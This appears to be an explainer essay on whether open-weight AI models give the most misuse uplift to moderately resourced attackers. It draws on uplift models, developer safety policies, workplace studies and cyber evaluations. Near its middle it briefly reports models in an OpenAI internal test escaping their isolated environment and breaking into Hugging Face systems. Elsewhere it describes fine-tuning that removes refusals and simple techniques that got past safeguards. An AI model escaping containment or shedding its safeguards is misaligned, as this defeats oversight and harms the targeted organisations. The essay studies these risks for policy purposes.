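# Do open-weight AI models mainly help moderately resourced attackers?

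## What does the argument claim?

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model can turn an input, such as a question, into a useful answer. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a paid connection. This arrangement, called closed access, lets the developer refuse requests, log them and cut users off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, after which they cannot monitor or recall the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats a model as open if its weights are available, while noting that developers differ in what else they release, such as training data, code and documentation.

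Critics of open weights worry about loss of control. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that a licence forbidding misuse is hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore, and that nobody can undo a release. Built-in refusals don't help much either. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by experts from some 30 countries, people who hold the weights can get round a model's safeguards and can also fine-tune it (train it further) for harmful work. The same freedom also brings benefits, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says include adapting models to minority languages, keeping sensitive data on one's own machine, and letting many more researchers look for flaws.

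The argument that open weights mainly help moderately resourced attackers starts by dividing attackers according to their resources. Much of the debate treats "malicious actors" as a single group when comparing the benefits of open weights with their misuse.

### Uplift, and uplift from open release

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group a model and a similar group only ordinary tools, such as internet search, then comparing how well the two groups do.

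That comparison shows what AI adds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights, because the attacker may have had other AI to use. The marginal uplift of open release is what an attacker gains beyond what closed models, other open models and ordinary tools already give. Kapoor and colleagues brought this idea into the debate as "marginal risk" and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly assessed it.

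The two quantities can differ widely. Suppose a fraud gang can write 100 convincing emails a day by hand, 1,000 with a closed model whose refusals it has learned to get around, and 1,100 with an open model. The open model's uplift over working by hand is 1,000 emails a day, but the marginal uplift of its release is only 100. If the closed model's developer permanently bans the gang, the marginal uplift rises to 1,000, even though neither model has changed.

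Open models also tend to trail closed ones. Semafor reported in August 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. An attacker with free use of the best closed model would therefore gain little raw capability from an open one, but would avoid refusals, logs and bans.

### Three groups of attackers

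A novice has few resources and little training in the field of attack. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored online forums after announcing GPT-2, an early language model whose larger versions it held back for months. The team found people discussing how to misuse the model. They were probably novices, and showed so little understanding of machine learning that the team thought a serious attack unlikely.

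A moderately resourced attacker is a trained individual, criminal group, firm or smaller state programme that has real skill and some money but cannot build a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Criminals affiliated with the hacking group ShinyHunters are one example. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers a threat report by the AI company Anthropic that includes their breaches.

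A leading state is one with top-tier offensive programmes, whether or not it has frontier AI of its own. Russia, for example, is a leading state because its hacking and nuclear programmes are top-tier, even though its AI companies are not.

As the Russian case suggests, skill, money, organisation and AI capacity need not rise together, so attackers cannot be neatly ranked from weak to strong. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes six attributes for describing an attacker, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator chooses a tier for each attribute separately.

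| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant to the attack | Has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster does everything | Institution of 100 or more people with formal knowledge management |
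| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities, sustained over time |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more |

Zhang's example is a small cell of homegrown extremists, who might have little money or equipment but a good deal of knowledge and patience. Both this cell and a rich sect with no scientists fall somewhere between a novice and a state, but they would want quite different things from a model. "The middle" covers many such kinds of attacker, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

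### The argument in steps

The argument also depends on the ideas of substitutes and complementary skills. A substitute is another way to get an equally useful capability: training a model, stealing one, copying one from the outputs of a hosted service, or waiting for a rival's release. Complementary skills are what an attack needs besides the model's output, namely training, judgement, people, money, equipment and access to targets. They include tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

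1. Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone able to run it, free of the developer's refusals, logs and bans.
2. Leading states have good substitutes, so publication adds little to what they can do.
3. Novices lack complementary skills, so a model alone does not take them far.
4. Moderately resourced attackers have many of the complementary skills and lack good substitutes.
5. Therefore open weights give more to moderately resourced attackers than to novices or leading states.

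A graph of uplift against resources would be an inverted U, low at both ends and highest in the middle. Premises 2 to 4 are claims about the world, and each could be false even if the others are true. A leading state with weak AI companies may find theft harder than premise 2 assumes. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes supplies some of the judgement that, according to premise 3, is missing. A criminal group that can get what it wants from a closed model already has a substitute, contrary to premise 4. Even if all the premises are roughly true, whether the curve peaks in the middle depends on the size of each effect, and a formal model is needed to work that out.

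People also draw different conclusions from these premises. One is that moderately resourced attackers gain the most from having AI at all. Another is that they gain the most from open release in particular. The strongest is that they cause most of the added harm.

None of these guarantees the next. The fraud gang gained a lot from AI but little from open release. Novices might gain the most from AI overall, through ordinary chatbots, while only better-equipped attackers can host and retrain an open model. Total harm depends on the number of attackers as well as how much each one gains. Suppose publication lets each of 100 criminal groups do $20,000 more damage a year, and each of 10,000 novices $1,000 more. Each group gains twenty times as much as a novice, but the novices together add $10 million of damage a year, compared with $2 million from the groups.

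### Where the argument comes from

The earliest explicit statement of the argument appears to be by Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and singled out two factors on the attackers' side. These were whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, which they called "counterfactual possession", and whether attackers can absorb and apply it. They wrote that those who gain most from publication are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently.

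They wrote about research in general and applied the idea to model weights in an appendix. They argued that different parts of a publication help different people. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, code helps less capable ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. The zone can also extend further in either direction. It includes very capable attackers when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and it includes beginners when using the published work takes almost no skill, as with some ready-made code for breaking into computers.

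Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the marginal approach on one point. A developer who reasons about marginal uplift will conclude that its own release adds little if a rival releases something similar. They thought researchers should ignore that consideration and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, because otherwise every developer can use another's release to excuse its own.

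The division into three groups is slightly older than the argument. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers of GPT-2 into low-skilled people, those with moderate programming skills and resources, and highly skilled, well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. They judged the third group most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and saw minimal immediate risk of a fully working malicious application from the middle group, so they did not conclude that the middle group mattered most. They also warned that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people misuse the model, which is an early objection to premise 3.

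Later writers more often used parts of the argument than the whole. Seger and colleagues (2023) applied Shevlane and Dafoe's two factors to open models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, but cautioned that the balance varies with the model, the use and what the developer releases. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as criminal syndicates and hacktivists, who now have access to operations that once required a state's resources. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open release can lower the barrier to misuse for "well-resourced actors", and later that future models will probably give significant help to motivated users with average expertise, who could be the same group or a different one.

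### How AI developers describe the attacker

Among developers' policies, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, comes closest to making the argument. Like the previous version, it says that "low to medium resourced actors" would be likely to get the most uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google uses this point to explain how tightly it needs to guard its weights. It reasons that these actors are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as the crime syndicates in the middle of a five-tier ranking by RAND, an American research organisation.

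This supports less of the argument than it may seem to. Google groups low- and medium-resourced attackers together, so it does not claim that novices gain less than moderately resourced attackers. A footnote explains that Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so its claim is about AI rather than open release. On hacking, Google says that a highly capable model might interest well-resourced states, which is in tension with premise 2. Still, the remark about theft is relevant to open weights, because if the attackers with the most to gain cannot steal a model, publishing it removes a real obstacle for them.

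Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for two sorts of attacker. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and its wording has changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 the example, in version 3.1, was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since a revision that May it has been a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. A team like that still could not build a frontier model, so it belongs to the middle group despite the new label. The policy treats help to either sort of attacker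 as dangerous and does not compare how much each would gain.

Labels differ even more between companies. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the published safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026, for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, a small AI company, described one of its attackers unusually precisely, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area.

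In the quotations Zhang gathered, Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled attacker is someone with a STEM education, Anthropic describes an undergraduate STEM degree as a *basic* background, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The same chemistry graduate could count as a novice under one company's definition and a mid-level attacker under another's, so a finding that chemistry graduates gain a lot from AI would count for or against the inverted U depending on which definition one used. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no such descriptions, even though they cannot correct a mistake after release.

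This suggests that the argument is more often assumed than tested. Shevlane and Dafoe arrived at the Goldilocks zone by reasoning and illustrated it with a diagram that isn't based on data. Google states its judgement in one sentence, without accompanying evidence. Hacking offers the most misuse to observe, but RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) opens by acknowledging a "significant gap" in what is known about how the risk is spread across attackers, especially those below expert level. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the study to help fill that gap.

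## When would the gain peak in the middle?

Two simple calculations show which assumptions the inverted U depends on. One concerns substitutes, and the other how close an attacker already was to succeeding. Each puts the peak in the middle for some plausible numbers and at one end for others. The numbers used here are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for real attackers.

### What the attacker could have got anyway

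Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that both attackers and defenders could use. If the developer keeps the weights private, each group goes on looking for a substitute and finds one after an unpredictable wait. If the developer publishes, everyone has the capability at once. What release adds for a group by a given date is therefore the capability's usefulness to that group, multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute:

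gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

In this formula, q is usefulness, t is time in years, λ (lambda) is the rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e is about 2.718. The factor e^(−λt) is the chance that the group has not found a substitute by time t. This assumes the search is equally likely to succeed at every moment, however long the group has already looked. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a λ of 0.5 means an average wait of two years.

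If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route. Suppose a state has a rate of 2.0 per year for building its own model and 0.5 for theft and rival releases combined. Its total rate is 2.5, so its average wait is about five months. Here is how such a state might compare with two other attackers one year after release.

| Attacker (illustrative numbers) | Usefulness q | Rate λ | Chance of still having no substitute | Gain from release |
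|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Middle group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.44 |
| Leading state | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.08 |

The novice and the state gain almost the same small amount. The novice can do little with the capability, despite having almost no other way to get it. The state can do the most with it but would probably have had an equivalent by then.

In the table, usefulness rises sixfold from the novice to the middle group, while the chance of having no substitute falls by only about a fifth. From the middle group to the state, usefulness rises by two-thirds, but that chance falls by about nine-tenths. An inverted U generally requires usefulness to rise by a larger factor than that chance falls at the lower end of the scale, and by a smaller factor at the upper end.

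Changing one number can move the peak to either end. If the model guides beginners well enough to raise the novice's q from 0.1 to 0.5, the novice's gain becomes 0.48, the largest of any attacker's. If the state has no company able to build a frontier model and must rely on theft and rival releases, its λ falls to 0.5, its gain rises to 0.61 and it gains the most. In a similar example from Commey, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from release after a year (0.68 against 0.61), because the capability is five times as useful to them.

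The answer also depends on how long ago the model was released. On the day of release nobody has had time to find a substitute, so each group's gain equals its q and the state leads with 1.0. With the numbers in the table, the middle group overtakes the state after about 12 weeks and stays ahead for about seven years. After that the novice leads, though by then the gain is only about 0.07. Two people who accept the same facts could therefore disagree about who gains most if one is worried about the first weeks after a release and the other about the following years.

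Several of Commey's assumptions fit open weights poorly:

- Groups find substitutes independently of one another. In practice, a rival's open release gives one to everybody on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such shared events.
- Each group's rate stays constant. Cheaper training and a growing stock of rival models would push it up over time.
- A group either has an adequate substitute or has none. A gang that can get a closed model to do two-thirds of a job doesn't fit either description.
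- In the basic version, a group can use published weights immediately. An extension adds a delay for each group.

In another extension, Commey lets groups choose how hard to search for a substitute, and finds that those who value access more, or can search more easily, search harder and find one sooner. This is a reason to expect the gain to fall among the best-resourced attackers, because the attackers with the most use for a capability would also tend to find a substitute soonest.

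Commey mainly compares release policies and does not claim that there is an inverted U. The paper sorts attackers into two kinds rather than three. One kind, "sophisticated adversaries", can pursue substitutes even when a developer restricts access, for example by stealing weights, copying a hosted model or buying access through intermediaries. Commey's examples of organisations that might do so include organised criminal groups as well as state agencies. Part of the middle group is therefore in the same category as states, which counts against the premise that moderately resourced attackers lack good substitutes.

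The other kind are "opportunistic" attackers, whose numbers grow as access gets easier. Commey assumes they have almost no substitutes, with a λ near zero, so release gives them nearly the full usefulness of the capability. That could be a lot or very little, depending on their q. Commey lists six quantities that the model needs but nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how many attackers would be enabled only by an easy public release.

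### How close the attacker already was

So far we have treated usefulness as a number without explaining where it comes from. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers one way to explain it, using "gates" and "ladders". A gate is the threshold at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular attacker. A ladder is the expertise, money, equipment, people and access that the attacker can use to reach that threshold.

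Attackers already have some of the skills and resources they need. AI can supply some of what they lack, for instance by writing code or working out why a step failed, but not everything. It may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges. An attacker who lacks one thing may now succeed, while one who lacks many still fails, and one who could already achieve the outcome gains nothing for that outcome. Who benefits depends on how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not on how much harm it would do.

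To turn this picture into a curve, let the chance of success depend on the sum of two numbers: skill, meaning everything the attacker brings, and the help that AI adds. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the logistic function, which has an S shape:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(skill + help)))

When skill and help add up to zero, the chance of success is 50%. At −4 it is about 2%, and at 3 about 95%. The curve is almost flat at both ends and steep in between, so the same amount of help adds most for an attacker on the steep part. The gains below are increases in that chance. The last column shows a harder attack, which subtracts 4 from the sum.

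| Attacker (illustrative numbers) | Skill | Gain with help of 2 | Gain with help of 6 | Gain with help of 2, harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | −4 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Middle group | −1 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Leading state | 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

With help of 2, the gain peaks in the middle, even though nobody in this example has a substitute. The novice's chance of success rises from 2% to 12%, so the novice still usually fails. The middle group's chance rises from 27% to 73%. The state has little room to improve because it started at 95%.

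If a better model raises the help to 6, the novice in the table succeeds 88% of the time and gains more than the middle group. The novice overtakes the middle group once help passes 5. For this function, the gain is largest for an attacker whose skill is minus half the help, so the peak is at −1 with help of 2 and at −3 with help of 6. On these assumptions, each improvement in the models moves the peak towards less skilled people, so a finding that the middle gains most from one generation of models might not hold for the next.

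A harder attack moves the peak toward better-resourced attackers. In the last column, only the state is close enough to the gate for modest help to matter. The same model could therefore help criminals most in one kind of attack and states most in another, so we may learn little about nuclear weapons from results for email fraud.

The two calculations can be combined. Multiplying each logistic gain, which is the uplift from AI, by the chance that the attacker would have no substitute gives the marginal uplift of open release. With help of 2 and the earlier rates, the gains from release after a year are 0.10 for the novice, 0.34 for the middle group and less than 0.01 for the state. With help of 6, they are 0.82, 0.54 and less than 0.01. Substitutes reduce the state's gain further, but the peak still moves to novices, who have the fewest substitutes.

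The state's usefulness was 1.0 in the substitutes example, where it did not yet have the capability and could exploit it better than anyone else. It is only 0.04 here with help of 2, where the state can already carry out the attack. Both situations occur, which is one reason a single curve cannot describe all misuse.

The logistic function also leaves out some gains. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the function has to show a small gain for a highly skilled attacker. But a state that already breaks into most of its targets might use AI to attack 1,000 of them instead of ten. CSIS counts greater speed, scale, reliability and concealment as ways a capability becomes more dangerous, and a measure of success in a single attack can miss all of them.

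Combining everything into a single skill score also overstates what unbalanced attackers can do, because in that score plenty of money can make up for a complete lack of know-how. Zhang's rich sect with no scientists would score as a middling attacker, even though a single step it can't complete might stop it.

### Does AI replace skill or reward it?

The logistic example gives every attacker the same amount of help, but real users may get different amounts. Beginners get more than experts if the model supplies what the user lacks, while experts get more if it takes skill to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer. This could determine where the peak falls. For example, a novice who can extract only 2 of the 6 units of help from the better model gains 0.10 instead of 0.86, and the peak stays in the middle.

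Economists have studied this question in ordinary jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed, and the quality of their work dropped slightly.

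The less skilled agents also began to write more like the best ones, which suggests that they were learning good practice from the assistant. Agents who had used it for a few months handled chats faster than before even when it was down, so some of the benefit seemed to last. If misuse works the same way, someone who learns from a closed model could keep part of the uplift after the developer bans them.

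Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an AI assistant drafted diagnoses and solutions at the start of customer chats. The weaker agents benefited most. Customers served by the top fifth of agents gave lower ratings and more often came back with the same problem. Agents handled several chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from a chat after using the assistant, so it probably disrupted their routines. These results fit a gain that falls at the highest skill levels, although skilled attackers could stop using AI if it slowed them down.

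A field experiment with small businesses in Kenya gave the opposite result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to get business advice from an AI assistant or not. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But the assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they chose to follow.

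This supports the premise that novice attackers lack complementary skills, including judgement. A support agent answers one customer at a time and can quickly see whether a suggestion worked, but a business owner has to decide which of many reasonable suggestions suits the business and may not find out for months whether it worked. Planning an attack over several weeks seems more like running a business, while writing a fraudulent email seems more like answering a customer.

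Who gains can also depend on which part of the job AI takes over. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which an AI chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and passed the rest to 40 sales agents. The skilled agents benefited most, while the less skilled ones became slower because they received only the harder cases. The review contrasts this with assistants that help workers moment to moment, which tend to even out differences in skill. As in the telemarketing experiment, a model that automates the easy parts of an attack may leave novices with only the parts they cannot do.

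The findings conflict even within programming, which is probably the closest of these jobs to hacking. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews three field experiments with 4,867 software developers in which an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers. It also cites a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In security contests, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that players with little expertise pursued approaches that didn't work on the harder challenges, while experts scored higher by telling the AI what they knew.

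In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) count seven recent studies in which AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers, and three in which AI widened the gap. They offer a mathematical model that could explain both results. In the model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to AI only if AI does it better than they do.

As another made-up example, suppose a job has two tasks and a worker's output is the square root of the product of the worker's scores on them. A strong worker scores 4 and 9, for an output of 6, and a weak worker scores 1 and 4, for an output of 2.

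1. AI that scores 4 on the first task raises the weak worker's output to 4 and does nothing for the strong worker. The gap between them falls from 4 to 2.
2. AI that scores 25 on the same task raises the weak worker's output to 10 and the strong worker's to 15. The gap grows to 5, because both now rely on AI for the first task and the strong worker is still better at the second.

As AI gets better at one task, the weak worker gains more at first, but the strong worker eventually gains more. The order can change if the workers are good at different things, because then it matters which task AI takes over. Attackers often differ in this way, as Zhang's extremist cell and rich sect do.

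This result seems to contradict the logistic example, in which better models moved the peak towards novices, but the two rest on different assumptions. The logistic function has a ceiling, whereas Benzell and Myers let a worker's output keep growing and leave one task to people. If AI gets good enough at every task, the gap in their model disappears. The effect on misuse therefore depends largely on what the attacker still has to do. If a model can handle nearly all the steps, novices can catch up. If an attack still requires laboratory work or access to a target, a better model may mostly benefit people who can already do that work or have that access.

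Applying the workplace results to attackers also calls for caution because even the least skilled support agents had been good enough to get the job. On the logistic curve, they may resemble the middle group more than the novice. With help of 2, an experiment limited to people with skill between −1 and 3 would show the least skilled gaining most, but it would not show that gains fall at skill levels below −1. A finding that weaker professionals benefit most is therefore compatible with an inverted U.

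Cruces and colleagues looked further down the scale by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina who did not all work for the same company. Participants had to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss. Without AI, the more educated group outscored the less educated group by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). With AI, both groups improved and the difference fell to 0.14. But everyone in the less educated group had at least a high school diploma, and the session took about 21 minutes. The researchers also designed the task to need no specialist knowledge, and it required none of the equipment or practical know-how that a serious attack can require.

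The workplace research also offers some direct evidence about what happens as models improve. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave 300 professional translators one of 13 AI models or no AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the time per task by 21.1% among translators who had been slower on an initial test and by 4.9% among the faster ones. Better models thus helped the less skilled translators more, as the logistic example suggests, although everyone in the study had worked as a translator for at least a year.

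A later experiment of the same kind, reported in another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Larger models produced better work on their own, but the work people did with their help was no better from one generation of models to the next. People seemed to stop once the result was good enough. If attackers do the same, a more capable model may save them time without improving their attacks, and the peak would move more slowly than you would expect from the model's own test scores.

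But Merali's participants used chatbots with few tools, and a person who hands over the whole job has less opportunity to hold the model back. CSIS notes that in some fields, AI acting on its own can now climb most or all of the ladder. In its main example, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models in an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The models found much of the route themselves. For attacks that an AI system can carry out this way, the attacker's knowledge would matter less than their ability to get such a system and keep it running.

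## What does open release add to closed access, and who can use it?

Most attackers can already get a capable AI system by opening an account with a developer. Open weights add only what an account doesn't provide: the ability to remove refusals permanently, freedom from logging and bans, private retraining, low running costs, and a copy that nobody can take back. Each advantage takes a different mix of skill, money and hardware to exploit, so they don't all help the same attackers.

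### What holding the weights allows

OpenAI tested how completely someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, using its own open model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. This training takes some knowledge of machine learning, but only one person has to do it, because a beginner can download the result. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

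Some open models hardly need altering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

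Z.ai gave the next version, GLM-5.3, several layers of protection, though critics told Baptista and Chen that these become harder to enforce once people download the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but SaferAI's result for the earlier version is consistent with their findings.

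Escaping logs and bans is harder, because it depends on where the model runs. People who run an open model on their own machines don't reveal their requests to anyone, but they need the machines and the skill to keep them working. People who rent an open model from a hosting company gain no privacy, because they still send their requests to a business that could keep logs and close accounts. A ban disrupts them less than it would with a closed model, since another host may offer the same one.

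Keeping a permanent copy of an open model takes little more than storage. According to Forkast, the weights of Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A permanent copy is most useful to attackers who plan over months, because a closed developer might tighten its safeguards during that time. But the copy does not improve by itself, so it falls further behind the best closed models over time.

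### Retraining a model for harm

An attacker with the weights can also train a model to be better at the harmful task itself. OpenAI tested how far this could go before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker close to the definition of moderately resourced, with technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

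They then trained the model as an attacker would, using OpenAI's most effective training techniques. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. Yet in OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, on one measure by a single point and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1, a rival open model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

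Retraining barely improved hacking ability. A small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools rather than gaps in security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk, since another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. This is unusually direct evidence about what one open release adds for moderately resourced attackers, and it suggests that they gained little because they already had substitutes. But the team did not simulate a novice or a state, so the study cannot show whether moderately resourced attackers gained more than novices or states did.

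The result also depends on which models gpt-oss was compared with. In biology, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent a closed model whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed. Attackers who could not bypass those safeguards would gain more from gpt-oss than this comparison suggests. But the team did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them.

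The researchers acknowledged that they had used limited data and simple tools, and that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could still add up to a dangerous capability. Shevlane and Dafoe have a similar worry about developers who judge only their own marginal effect.

### How far behind open models are

The lag of four to seven months in hacking ability mentioned earlier comes from tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks. The easiest are within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest are typical of someone with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek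 V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched one released five months before it.

AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a wider gap of six to ten months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, likewise found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

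*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which came out soon afterwards, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of exploiting known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So a lag of a few months may not matter to an attacker who wants a phishing email, but it can determine whether an attack on a browser works at all.

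The security firm Irregular found something similar when it ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 is the first open model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, though the strongest closed models keep a clear advantage on the hardest tests. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved any of these scenarios. By October 2026, GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 such scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

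Other researchers have measured the lag with broader indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also looks at general ability, and counts back from an open model's release to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

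| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
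| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Because the tests differ, Barry's figure doesn't necessarily mean that the gap in hacking has widened since July. A model's general ability can also be a poor guide to its hacking ability. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model with the shortest lag in the table. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

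Closed models have kept improving too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no deliberately planted way in.

For that test and the Kimi K3 comparison, the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public cannot do. The published gaps may therefore make open models look less useful to attackers than they are. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards may do better with an open model that is six months behind.

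### What a low running cost is worth

AISI also estimated that one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two, but it was also much cheaper on short tasks that both it and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, at $0.28 a task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

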